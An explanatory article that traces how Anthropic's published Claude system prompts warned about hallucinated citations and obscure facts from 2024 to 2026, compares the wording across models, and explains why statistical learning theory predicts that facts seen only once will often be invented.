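# Claude's system-prompt warnings about hallucinated citations and obscure facts

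## System prompts, hallucination and calibration

In 2024, Anthropic's system prompt for its AI language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 included two instructions about hallucination, which means stating something false as if it were fact. When a user asked about a very obscure person, object or topic, Claude was to end its answer with a reminder that it might hallucinate. Whenever it mentioned or cited a particular article, paper or book, it was to say that it had no access to search or a database, that it might hallucinate citations, and that the user should double-check them. Both instructions are in Anthropic's public archive, *System Prompts*.

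The wording of the warnings alone is not evidence that Claude made things up all the time, or that it had a good sense of its own limits. To interpret the warnings, one needs to know what kind of text they belonged to, how a language model comes to invent a reference, and what would make a warning good.

### What a system prompt is

A system prompt is text that a model's operator places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. The user normally does not see it. The model processes the prompt like the rest of the conversation, and the prompt does not change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

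Carrigan (2024), in *What makes Claude Claude?*, reproduces an explanation that Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, gave in March 2024 of why the company uses system prompts. They supply live information such as the date, and they let Anthropic adjust behaviour after training, until the next round of training can do the job properly. On that account, the hallucination warnings look like a temporary fix, added because changing the prompt was quicker than retraining Claude. The software developer Simon Willison came to a similar view when Anthropic first published the prompts, remarking in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024) that parts of them hint at annoying habits in the underlying model that the company had tried to correct. A warning in the prompt is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic saw a problem, but poor evidence of how big the problem was, since adding a sentence takes about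 the same effort whether the fault is rare or common.

Anthropic has published Claude's system prompts since August 2024, starting with prompts for three models dated July 12 of that year. It publishes only the core prompt of the Claude apps, not everything Claude receives. According to the index page, Anthropic's *System prompts*, as it stood in late 2026, the company publishes one version for current models, which some chats use with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with search on, use unpublished versions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.1, a model of that year, about a rule missing from the published text. The model replied that further blocks follow the core prompt, among them "web search and citation guidelines". A model's description of its own prompt is weak evidence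 on its own, but this one agrees with what Anthropic states. Outsiders therefore cannot read the official 2026 instructions on how Claude should cite when it can search.

The published prompts also do not apply to the API, through which developers use Claude directly and write their own system prompts. Researchers who send Claude thousands of questions nearly always use the API, so they test Claude without the warning unless they add it themselves. For example, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, collected 17,443 references from four models, one of them a Claude Sonnet. They ran the models at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose the most probable continuation at every step. The API offered that setting and the Claude apps did not, so the Claude model they tested most likely did not have the warning.

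A study of this kind can measure how often Claude invents references, but not whether Claude would have told an app user to check them. The error rates it finds should still roughly apply to the apps, because the 2024 instructions required Claude to add a note to its answer, not to answer differently. The match may not be exact, since a long system prompt can also change other behaviour.

### How a model recalls a fact or a reference

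According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a language model learns its own strategies from large amounts of data, and these strategies are "inscrutable" to its developers. Nobody writes facts into the model one by one. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* describes the training procedure. The model starts with random weights. It then predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a piece of text. When the prediction is wrong, the procedure nudges the weights towards values that would have given the right token. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are often good.

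The model answers a question the same way, by repeatedly producing a likely next token and adding it to the text. Without a search tool, it doesn't look anything up. UF Business Library's *Why Does AI Hallucinate?* tells students that a model faced with an obscure question calculates what would fit the pattern of a good response instead of looking up the answer.

A language model can reliably name the capital of France because its training data give the answer so many times, in so many phrasings, that "Paris" is far likelier than anything else. If a user instead asks when a minor nineteenth-century clockmaker died, the year might appear on only one parish website in all the training data. The model has learned from millions of other sentences that the answer should be a year, and that for this sort of person it should fall in the 1800s, but it may have learned almost nothing that favours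 1871 over 1868. Unless training has also taught it to decline, it will still give a year, in the same even tone it uses for "Paris".

Hallucination is especially bad with references. *GhostCite* (2026) points out that academic citations follow rigid templates, which a model can easily imitate. The model first produces a surname common in the field, then a title that suits both the surname and the user's question, a journal that prints such titles, and a plausible year, volume and page range. Each piece fits the ones before it because training rewarded that fit, but nothing in the process requires the pieces to have appeared together in a real publication.

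Zhao and colleagues inspected the failures by hand and found signs of this assembly. Each part of a citation looked right by itself, but the whole matched no real publication. The models put surnames from the right field into author lists that belong to no actual paper, and paired real journals and conferences with titles they never published. Some titles paraphrased real ones closely enough to seem familiar. The models also sometimes produced a well-formed but invalid DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication.

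In one experiment, the researchers asked each model for five references on a given question, then repeated the request with a limit on the years of publication, mostly to recent ones. For Claude Sonnet, the share of references that an automatic check could match to a real work fell from 38% to 12%. Only 1.5% of the references broke the rule about years, so the model nearly always gave a date that followed the instruction, even when the check found no matching paper.

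How much a model retains about a work depends heavily on how often the work appeared in its training data. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites earlier research by Niimi, which found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, so going from 10 to 100 citations helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Among references to real works, models get the title right most often and the DOI least often. This is expected if recall works by pattern, since a title carries meaning and a DOI is a nearly arbitrary string.

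A model also cannot answer reliably about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data run out or become sparse. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on public information up to July 2025 (the training data cutoff), but its knowledge was most extensive and reliable only up to January 2025 (the reliable knowledge cutoff). A plausible reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event or a paper for years, so when training ends, little has been written about the latest months. A paper from those months is therefore obscure in the training data, even if it later becomes famous. Not every model has this gap, and Willison notes that Anthropic lists June 2026 as both dates for Fable 5.1.

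### Three ways a citation can be wrong

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist. A citation with wrong details refers to a real work but gets the year, an author or the DOI wrong. An unsupported citation refers to a real work, possibly with every detail correct, but the claim it is cited for does not appear in that work.

Published rates of fabricated citations depend on where researchers draw the line between fabrication and wrong details. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a study in which Ansari sorted 100 "fabricated" citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 66 were entirely invented, while 27 had only some details corrupted. Counting only works that do not exist would give a noticeably smaller number. Automatic checks make the distinction even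 less clear. Zhao and colleagues classed references with a partial match as "unresolved", and when they checked 35 of those by hand, 16 were fabricated and 4 were real.

Unsupported citations are a different problem because detecting them requires reading the source, not just looking up its title. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sorts the ways a citation can misrepresent its source into nine categories and gives published examples of all but "Other". People make these errors as well as models. *GhostCite* cites an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that scholars copy a substantial share of their citations from other papers without consulting the original.

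The 2024 citation warning fitted the first two kinds best. A user who followed it and found the title would reasonably feel reassured, but would not have learned whether the paper supported the claim. For chats with web search, Anthropic instead asks users, in its help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?*, to review the sources Claude cites, since the original may contain context that Claude's summary left out.

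### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

The same help page describes "hallucinating" as Claude writing things that look correct but are badly mistaken. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", because a hallucination in medicine is a false perception, and a language model answering from memory is not perceiving anything. Some patients with memory disorders confabulate by filling a gap with an invented recollection, fluently and without intending to deceive, which is closer to the example of the clockmaker's date of death. Astral Codex Ten prefers to avoid both medical terms and call these answers guesses, arguing that training is guessing from start to finish.

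In its system prompt, Anthropic told Claude to use the term "hallucinate" because the user would understand it. That seems a sensible choice for a warning, whether or not the term is psychologically accurate.

### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. Suppose Claude answers 100 questions, stating 70% confidence in each answer. It is well calibrated if 70 answers are right, and overconfident by 25 percentage points if 45 are.

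Discrimination is how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones, whatever the overall error rate. If 20 out of 100 answers are wrong, a warning that appears on 18 of the wrong answers and only 7 of the 80 right ones has good discrimination. A warning on all 100 answers would cover every error, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If it assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers and 80 are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

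Abstention means declining to answer, or to name a source, instead of guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. If it guesses at the other 40 and gets 4 right, it scores 64 right and 36 wrong. If it abstains, it scores 60 right and none wrong. Counting only right answers therefore favors guessing. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* suggests that developers give Claude explicit permission to say "I don't know", and states that this can drastically reduce false information. Under the two 2024 warnings, Claude was to answer or cite and then add the caution, rather than abstain.

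Claude was to attach the citation warning to every citation, accurate or not, so the warning could not help a user identify which references to distrust. The obscure-fact warning was conditional, so it could help a user identify less reliable answers, provided that Claude makes more errors on obscure subjects and can recognise those subjects. Either assumption could prove false. One could test whether the warning tracked error by comparing the error rates of answers with and without it.

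Neither warning contained a number, so it is hard to infer from them how often Claude made things up. "May hallucinate" is true of a model that invents one reference in fifty and of one that invents half of them. Any rate has to come from actual counts, read with attention to what was counted and whether Claude could search at the time. Search also removed the reason given in the citation warning, which was that Claude had no search tool or database. Only audits of the references can show whether search removed the errors too, or replaced fabricated citations with unsupported ones that are harder to notice.

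## How the warnings read in each Claude prompt, 2024 to 2026

The system prompt for the Claude 3 models, which Anthropic launched in March 2024, had no warning about hallucination and didn't mention obscure facts or citations. Askell posted the text that month, along with the explanation that Carrigan reproduces. Anthropic told Claude to answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would, to keep its answers to simple questions short, and to help people express widely held views even if it disagreed with them.

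The earliest prompts in Anthropic's archive are dated July 12, 2024. The one for Claude Opus 3 includes a hallucination warning, so Anthropic had added it within about four months of the model's public launch.

The table gives the instructions on obscure facts and citations in each published prompt. "None" means the prompt had no such instruction, though it may still have told Claude how to handle events after its knowledge cutoff.

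| Prompt | Obscure or uncertain facts | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 at launch, March 2024 | None | None |
| Haiku 3, July 12, 2024 | None | None |
| Opus 3, July 12, 2024 | Warn if the answer contains much precise, obscure information | None |
| Sonnet 3.5, July 12 to November 22, 2024 | Warn if the question is about something very obscure | Warn whenever Claude mentions or cites a particular work |
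| Haiku 3.5, text only, under the heading October 22, 2024 | Same as Sonnet 3.5, with caveats limited to one sentence | Same as Sonnet 3.5, with the same limit |
| Haiku 3.5, text and images, under the same heading but written in 2025 | Same as Sonnet 3.5 | Name no works on niche topics |
| Sonnet 3.7, February 24, 2025 | Warn about very obscure subjects, very recent events and some AI topics | Name no works on niche topics |
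| Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, May to August 2025 | None | None |
| Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, September 2025 to January 2026 | None | None |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, February to April 2026 | Tell the user when not "absolutely certain", and point to web search | None |
| Opus 5, November 9, 2026 | Tell the user when "not certain", and suggest web search | None |

### The July 2024 prompts

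Haiku 3, the fastest of the three models in the July 2024 archive, had no warning. Its whole prompt was seven sentences long. Anthropic probably left the warning out to keep the prompt short, since the prompt also lacks Opus 3's instructions about controversial topics and links Claude can't open. Smaller models generally retain fewer rare facts, so if Anthropic had assigned warnings by error rate, Haiku 3 should have been the first to get one. A missing warning is therefore poor evidence that a model didn't need one. This also applies to the Claude 4 prompts, which have no warning either.

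Anthropic told Opus 3 to end its answer with a "succinct reminder" that it may hallucinate if the answer contained a lot of precise information about a very obscure person, object or topic. This meant information that probably appears on the internet no more than once or twice. Claude was to leave the reminder out if the information probably appeared online many times, even when the subject was relatively obscure. Opus 3's prompt had no warning about citations.

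For Sonnet 3.5, Anthropic kept the threshold of "once or twice on the internet" but applied it to what the user had asked for. It also dropped the exemption and added the citation warning.

The two versions of the obscure-fact warning often give the same result, but they can differ. If a user asks about the nineteenth-century clockmaker from the previous section and Claude replies only that it knows nothing about him, Claude should still add that it may hallucinate under the Sonnet 3.5 wording, because the question was about an obscure person. It should not do so under the Opus 3 wording, because the answer contains no precise information that could be wrong.

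Suppose a user asks a broad question about the history of English clockmaking, and Claude volunteers the clockmaker's dates as an illustration. The Sonnet 3.5 wording doesn't call for a warning, because the question isn't obscure. The Opus 3 wording might, if the answer had enough such details. In principle, the Opus 3 wording is better because it applies to the answer, which is the part that can be false. But it is also harder to follow, because Claude has to review what it has just written. Both versions require Claude to estimate how often something appears online, and neither prompt gives it a way to check.

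The Sonnet 3.5 prompt required Claude to give the citation warning "always" when it mentioned or cited particular articles, papers or books, without making an estimate of this kind. Read literally, this covers a reply that mentions *On the Origin of Species*. Anthropic presumably had lists of academic references in mind, but it didn't exempt famous works the way the Opus 3 prompt exempted widely available facts.

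Anthropic revised the Sonnet 3.5 prompt three times, on September 9, October 22 and November 22, 2024. It rewrote much of the surrounding text, but its only change to the two warnings was to replace "user" with "human". In September, it also told Claude never to describe events that may have happened after its knowledge cutoff as unverified or as rumors. In October, it added that Claude should not imply that such events had only allegedly happened, since Claude "can't know either way". Apparently Claude had been doubting real news that it had not seen in training, which is nearly the opposite of hallucination.

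### Haiku 3.5 and the one-sentence limit

Haiku 3.5's text-only prompt contains both warnings in almost the same words as the Sonnet 3.5 prompt. But in its final paragraph, Anthropic told Claude not to add too many caveats, not to mention its potential mistakes unless relevant, and not to mention both its mistakes and its cutoff date in one response. Anthropic also limited caveats to one sentence per response.

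The two sets of instructions are barely compatible. If a user asked for papers about an obscure person, Claude had to explain in a single sentence that it might hallucinate about the person, that it couldn't search, that it might hallucinate the citations too, and that the user should check them. The paragraph reads as if an earlier version of the prompt had produced too many disclaimers and Anthropic had then capped them.

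The archive dates this prompt October 22, 2024, but that date is uncertain. The text refers to the "Claude Developer Platform" and gives support and documentation addresses that otherwise first appear in the Sonnet 4.5 prompt of September 29, 2025. The prompt for chats with images, under the same heading, mentions Sonnet 3.7, a model from February 2025. An older copy of the archive, which Anthropic had online after the release of Claude 4, has no entry for Haiku 3.5.

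Anthropic seems to have added Haiku 3.5 to the archive well after October 2024, using text it had edited since then. If so, it updated the product details in Haiku 3.5's prompt around autumn 2025 but kept the hallucination warnings, months after releasing Claude 4 without them in its prompt. This suggests that Anthropic dropped the warnings model by model rather than deciding at one point that Claude should stop giving them. Alternatively, whoever updated the addresses may not have been reviewing the rest of the prompt.

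### Sonnet 3.7 and the rule against naming works

The Sonnet 3.7 prompt of February 24, 2025 has the broadest obscure-fact warning of any published Claude prompt. It covers very obscure subjects and any "very recent event, release, research, or result". Anthropic also told Claude to warn users that it might be hallucinating about obscure or specific AI topics, including Anthropic's part in AI advances.

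Both additions make sense because recent facts are rare in the training data. AI topics are difficult both because they are recent and because users tend to assume Claude has inside knowledge about itself. Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic stated that Claude knew about the company and its models only from the prompt and public information, and that it had no particular access to the data or methods used to train it.

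Claude was also to suggest that users verify what it told them, but not to name a website or other source for doing so. Anthropic gave no reason for this restriction. One plausible reason is that a model unsure of a fact may be equally unsure where to verify it, and could invent the website too.

The instruction on citations changed more. When someone asked about papers, books or articles on a niche topic, Claude was now supposed to explain what it knew about the topic without citing particular works, and tell the person that it couldn't share such information "without access to search or a database". Under the Sonnet 3.5 instruction, Claude was supposed to cite works and then add a warning.

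If a user asked for five papers on the finances of clockmakers' guilds, Sonnet 3.5 was supposed to list them and warn that they might not exist. Sonnet 3.7 was supposed to describe what it knew about the guilds without giving any titles. The newer rule protects users who ignore warnings, but it also withholds any correct references Claude could have given.

The Sonnet 3.7 prompt required no caution when a user asked for the standard works on evolution. Anthropic had replaced a warning on every citation with a restriction on some of them. This would be an improvement if Claude's invented references were concentrated in niche topics and Claude could tell which topics were niche. But any user who received a wrong reference on a mainstream subject would be worse off, because they no longer got a reminder to check.

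Haiku 3.5's prompt for chats with images has the same rule about niche topics, alongside the older and narrower obscure-fact warning. Anthropic evidently treated the two as separate instructions that it could combine differently for different models.

### Web search and the Claude 4 prompts

Anthropic launched web search in Claude on March 20, 2025, less than a month after the date of the Sonnet 3.7 prompt. It first offered the feature to paying users in the United States, with Sonnet 3.7 as the model.

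The older copy of the archive shows the same Sonnet 3.7 text after the release of Claude 4, so Anthropic had not published a revised version for chats that could search. The official text still included the line about "access to search or a database" two months after search arrived, though the wording still fit fairly well. The Sonnet 3.5 warning had Claude tell users that it had no access to search, which would have been false in a chat with the tool. The Sonnet 3.7 rule had Claude explain what it could not do *without* search, so it would reasonably no longer apply once Claude could search. The published text alone doesn't establish what Sonnet 3.7 received in a chat with search turned on.

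The Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 prompts, dated May 22, 2025, contain neither warning. They don't use the word "hallucinate" and have no rule about citing papers or books. The closest instruction is for Claude to check, if uncertain, whether a person's message contains a false statement or presupposition, which concerns the user's errors more than Claude's own.

Anthropic kept the instructions about the knowledge cutoff. If a user asked about current news, Claude was to give its most recent information and add that things might have changed. Anthropic also wrote the result of the November 2024 US presidential election into the prompt. Supplying a fact is much more dependable than warning about it, but it only works for the few facts Anthropic can predict people will ask about.

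The Sonnet 4.5 prompt of September 29, 2025 is the first published prompt to mention search as a tool. Anthropic told Claude to search without asking permission when asked about events that might postdate its cutoff, and to be especially careful to search about deaths, elections, appointments and major incidents. It also told Claude not to be overconfident about the validity of search results "or lack thereof". The caution about missing results is sensible, because finding no report of a death doesn't show that the person is alive.

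This passage was gone from the published prompt within two months. In the November 19, 2025 version, Claude no longer searches by itself. It tells the person they can turn on the web search tool, and it avoids confirming or denying later events because it can't verify them if search is off. The published text had become a prompt for chats without search, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement on its index page that chats with search use unpublished versions.

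### The return of a general rule about uncertainty

For more than eight months after the release of Claude 4, the published prompts contained no general instruction to flag doubtful facts. The January 18, 2026 prompts for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 still had none. Anthropic first added a new one to the Opus 4.6 prompt of February 5, 2026. It told Claude to say when it was "not absolutely certain" that what it recalled was true and pertinent to the question, and then to tell the person that they could turn on web search for more up-to-date information. Sonnet 4.6 received the same rule on February 17 and Opus 4.7 on April 16.

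Unlike the 2024 warnings, the new rule doesn't mention obscurity or the internet, so Claude no longer has to guess how many web pages contain a fact. It refers instead to Claude's certainty about the particular thing it is recalling, which is closer to what a user needs to know. It also points the user to a remedy inside the app, whereas the 2024 warnings left users to check by themselves.

A careful person is absolutely certain of very little, though, so a model that took "absolutely certain" literally would attach a caution to most of its answers. The caution would have the same weakness as the 2024 citation warning, which appeared on good and bad references alike. Anthropic presumably expected Claude to apply the standard loosely, but didn't specify in the text how loosely.

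It is also unclear which facts the rule covers. Its wording applies to any recalled fact, including the year a nineteenth-century clockmaker died, though a user asking about that doesn't need newer information. But Anthropic put the rule in the part of the prompt about the knowledge cutoff, directly between the instructions on current news and the offer of "more up-to-date information", so a reader could take it as a rule about facts that may have changed. The 2024 warning was about facts that few people had written down, but by 2026 the published instructions on uncertainty were mostly about facts that might be out of date.

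Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page with an Indonesian title and an English prompt, shows a shorter form of the rule as of November 9, 2026. Under this rule, Claude says when it is "not certain" that something it recalls is true and relevant, and suggests enabling web search "for newer information". Removing the word "absolutely" makes the standard more reasonable, but the rule still emphasizes recency.

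In the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to keep disclaimers and caveats brief and to spend most of the response on the main answer. The Opus 4.7 prompt already had a similar instruction. For Opus 5, Anthropic also listed stock phrases for Claude to avoid, including "honest caveat". So Claude should still express doubt, but briefly and without announcing it.

### Where Claude should not answer from memory

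The Opus 5 prompt has a much stricter rule about doses of over-the-counter medicine for children. Anthropic explains in the prompt that the dose depends on the child's weight and the specific product, and that a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler.

The rule applies only when the user has made clear that the medicine is for a child, and it exempts healthcare professionals asking for work. If the user gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude asks for both. If search is available, Claude looks for the product's label and confirms it against an official copy, for example on DailyMed, a US database of drug labels. It then reports the label's dose for that age and weight, along with any instruction to ask a doctor. If Claude can't search or can't find the label, it "doesn't give a number from memory" and refers the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the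 child's doctor. The rule was already in the prompt of October 30, 2026.

This rule resembles the one for niche references in the Sonnet 3.7 prompt. In both cases, Claude is supposed to withhold a specific detail that it could easily produce and that the user couldn't easily recognise as wrong. For the children's dose, however, an authoritative source exists and Anthropic could name it.

Anthropic has long used the same approach for questions about its own products. From October 2024, when a user asked how many messages they could send, Claude was to say that it didn't know and give the address of the support site. The Opus 5 prompt still has a similar rule. It also includes a short account of Anthropic suspending and then restoring access to two models in June and July 2026, after Claude's training data ended. Claude is to confirm these events if asked, and to check for newer information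 when it can search. For questions about recent events at Anthropic, the Sonnet 3.7 prompt had relied on a warning that Claude might be hallucinating.

These rules show that Anthropic was willing to have Claude decline to answer when an error would be harmful and a better source was easy to name. Most obscure facts met neither condition. For example, a wrong date for a clockmaker rarely hurts anyone, and there is no support site where Claude could send users for the right one.

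### The unpublished search instructions

The archive does not include the instructions Claude receives with the search tool, but some versions have leaked. In May 2025, soon after the release of Claude 4, users extracted the tool instructions from the model, and Willison discussed them on his blog. When search was on, Claude had to tag each claim from the search results with a pointer to the passage that supported it. If the results contained nothing relevant, Claude had to tell the user that and cite nothing.

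The leaked text also has a rule against inventing attributions, in a passage mainly about copyright. If Claude wasn't confident about the source of a statement, it was to leave the source out. This rule again calls for abstention, and it is broader than the Sonnet 3.7 prompt's rule for niche topics because it covers every subject.

A leaked prompt is weaker evidence than an official one, and a text from May 2025 can't establish what Claude received in late 2026. Fable 5.1's description of its own prompt suggests, however, that similar guidelines still existed then. The leak does show that Anthropic's unpublished prompts still addressed hallucinated citations at about the time its published prompts stopped mentioning them.

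The tagging requirement also makes it hard for Claude to cite a work that doesn't exist, because each citation has to point to a passage that the search tool returned. Claude can still attach a claim to a passage that doesn't support it.

### Why Anthropic removed the warnings

Anthropic's archive records the changes but not the reasons for them. The possible explanations are better training, the arrival of search, the warnings' move into unpublished text, and a dislike of caveats. More than one could be true, and the two warnings may have disappeared for different reasons.

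The case for better training starts from how Anthropic writes its prompts. In December 2024, Askell compared the method to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the program. The prompt's author collects messages to which the model responds badly, then looks for a prompt that makes it respond well. The author then looks for messages where the new instruction causes bad responses, corrects the instruction, adds more tests and repeats the process.

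The Opus 3 warning looks like a product of this method. Its main clause makes Claude give a warning it would otherwise omit. The exemption for widely available facts looks like a correction, added after Claude started warning people about things it knew well.

On this account, an instruction should disappear when a new model passes the tests without it. The technology writer Drew Breunig interpreted the changes this way in June 2025, when he compared the Sonnet 3.7 and Claude 4 prompts. He called many of the older instructions "hotfixes", a programmers' term for quick repairs to software already in use, and guessed that Anthropic had since dealt with the underlying problems in training.

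The prompts fit the pattern he describes, since several other corrections disappeared along with the hallucination warnings. The Sonnet 3.7 prompt instructed Claude to number each item when counting words or letters, to quote every constraint of a classic puzzle before solving it, and to avoid hackneyed imagery in poems. The Claude 4 prompts contain none of these instructions. The removals more likely had a common cause than a separate decision behind each one, and the obvious candidate is that the model was newly trained. The warnings also appear to have stayed in the prompt for Haiku 3.5, an older model, which supports this explanation.

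But Claude 4 could have passed such a test in several ways. It might have hallucinated less about obscure subjects, or hallucinated just as often but flagged its doubts without being told to. Or Anthropic might have changed the tests after deciding that an answer without a warning was acceptable. Removing the warning would mean that Claude had become more accurate only in the first case. The rule that appeared in February 2026 also suggests that training had not fully solved the problem, since Anthropic would otherwise have had little reason to tell Claude to admit uncertainty.

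Search explains the removal of the citation warning better than the removal of the obscure-fact warning. Anthropic had justified the citation warning by Claude's lack of search, which stopped being true for a growing number of chats from March 2025. The obscure-fact warning never depended on that justification. Search can't fully explain the removal of the citation warning either, because users could turn the tool off. With search off, Claude still recalled references from memory, as it had in 2024, but the published prompts from May 2025 to January 2026 contained no instruction to mention this.

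The leaked rule against made-up attributions is the best evidence that Anthropic moved its guidance into unpublished text. Anthropic also briefly included search instructions in the published Sonnet 4.5 prompt, then removed them while Claude continued to search, which suggests the same move. This explanation works for citations in chats with search, but less well for obscure facts. It also doesn't account for chats without search, because the leaked instructions came with the search tool.

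Many of the prompts discourage caveats. Haiku 3.5 had its one-sentence limit. From October 2024, Sonnet 3.5 was told never to open with remarks about its own honesty or directness. Sonnet 3.7 was told to give the shortest answer it could. A reminder at the end of every reply that mentions a book would fit poorly with all of these instructions. Yet the Sonnet 3.7 prompt also had the broadest obscure-fact warning, so Anthropic evidently saw no contradiction between short answers and warnings. In November 2025 it added a new caveat, telling Claude to remind people who ask for legal or financial advice that it is not a lawyer or financial advisor. Most of these instructions limit the length of caveats or rule out particular kinds, without telling Claude to hide its doubts.

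The most likely reason Anthropic dropped the obscure-fact warning is that a new model passed the old tests. The most likely reason it dropped the citation warning is the combination of search and its unpublished instructions. Distaste for caveats probably made both decisions easier. This is an inference from timing and wording, and an explanation from Anthropic could easily overturn it.

In May 2025, Willison compared system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did the thing they forbid. The citation warning is therefore good evidence that Claude had given people references that didn't exist. The removal of a warning is harder to interpret, because the model may have stopped making the mistake, Anthropic may have addressed it another way, or users may have complained about the warning. The prompts also can't show how often Claude followed its instructions, so Sonnet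 3.5 could have given a user a list of invented papers without any warning.

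## Why facts that appear only once or twice are often invented

Anthropic's 2024 prompts set the threshold for obscure information at "once or twice on the internet", without explaining the number. Learning theory partly supports this threshold. The number of facts that appear exactly once in a body of text indicates how many similar facts the text leaves out, and a model that imitates the text well will tend to fill those gaps with falsehoods.

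### Estimating what the training data left out

The underlying statistical tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a model's training data contain 1,000 statements of someone's birthday. Fifty celebrities account for 800 of them, with 16 statements each, and the other 200 each concern a person who appears only once. These singletons make up 20% of the statements, so by this estimate about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources will concern people whose birthdays the training data never gave.

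If we hide one of the 1,000 statements at random and look for the same person in the other 999, we fail only if the hidden statement was a singleton, which happens 20% of the time. The hidden statement is a fair stand-in for the next one, so the next one also has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. The 20% is a share of statements, whereas 80% of the people (200 of 250) are singletons.

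Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models. They considered arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well has to match how often each kind of statement occurs. If a fifth of birthday statements concern people missing from its training data, the model gives about a fifth of its probability for birthday statements to statements about such people. But nothing in the training data distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods.

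In its simplest form, their theorem states that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of singletons divided by $n$, the number of training documents. $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of true and false statements of the relevant kind, and Mis is the model's miscalibration. With a billion documents and a million false statements for every true one, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0002, which leaves the share of singletons minus the miscalibration. If half of all statements about people's lunches appear exactly once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

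A model is "calibrated" here if, when statements are grouped by the probability that the model would produce them, each group is as common in real text as in the model's output. This is an unusual meaning of the word, unrelated to stated confidence such as "I am 70% sure."

The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that the training data contain no errors, that documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, and that the model gets no prompt. Real training data are messier, which would usually make hallucination worse. A more doubtful assumption is regularity, which in its strict form means that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) explains this as the model having no reliable signal of truth outside the text it has seen. Real obscure facts are seldom that arbitrary. For example, a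 clockmaker who signed a clock in 1850 didn't die in 1840. Kalai and Vempala also prove weaker versions for less regular facts, and they concede that real-world complications could lower the minimum hallucination rate.

They also show that nobody can raise the bound much. Their proof uses an artificial model that memorises every fact in its training data. It usually repeats one of these facts, but at a rate equal to the share of singletons, it picks an unseen statement at random. This model is nearly calibrated, hallucinates no more often than the singleton share, and never gets a singleton wrong. So the theorem doesn't imply that Claude will misremember a fact it saw once. A high share of singletons suggests that many facts of the same kind are missing from the training data. If a clockmaker's death appears only on one parish website, many other clockmakers' deaths probably aren't recorded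 online at all.

The theorem gives no special weight to facts that appear twice. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, to cause hallucination about the kinds of facts that usually appear more than once. The justification for "or twice" in Anthropic's rule is instead that real networks memorise imperfectly.

### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

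The 2023 theorem is weak for birthdays. Each person has only 364 wrong dates, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which cancels almost any share of facts that appear only once. It also doesn't cover questions or the answer "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, dealt with these problems by comparing generation with an easier task, classifying statements as valid or invalid. Half of the test statements are valid and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can do this job if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. They prove that

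$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid?" task, $|V|$ is the number of valid responses, and $\delta$ is a weak measure of miscalibration.

Suppose a person's birthday is not in the training data, and the text the model imitates always gives a date. The model then assigns each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. It misclassifies all the true dates but none of the random errors, for an error rate of one half. Doubling this gives 1, from which we subtract 2/364 because there are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know". No date passes the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The model must therefore be wrong at least 99.5% of the time when it answers,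 and its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a more intuitive comparison. With enough labelled photos, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels are the pets' birthdays instead, no program, however advanced, will learn to predict them, because no pattern links the photos to the birthdays.

For arbitrary facts in general, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate sr, the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$:

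$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

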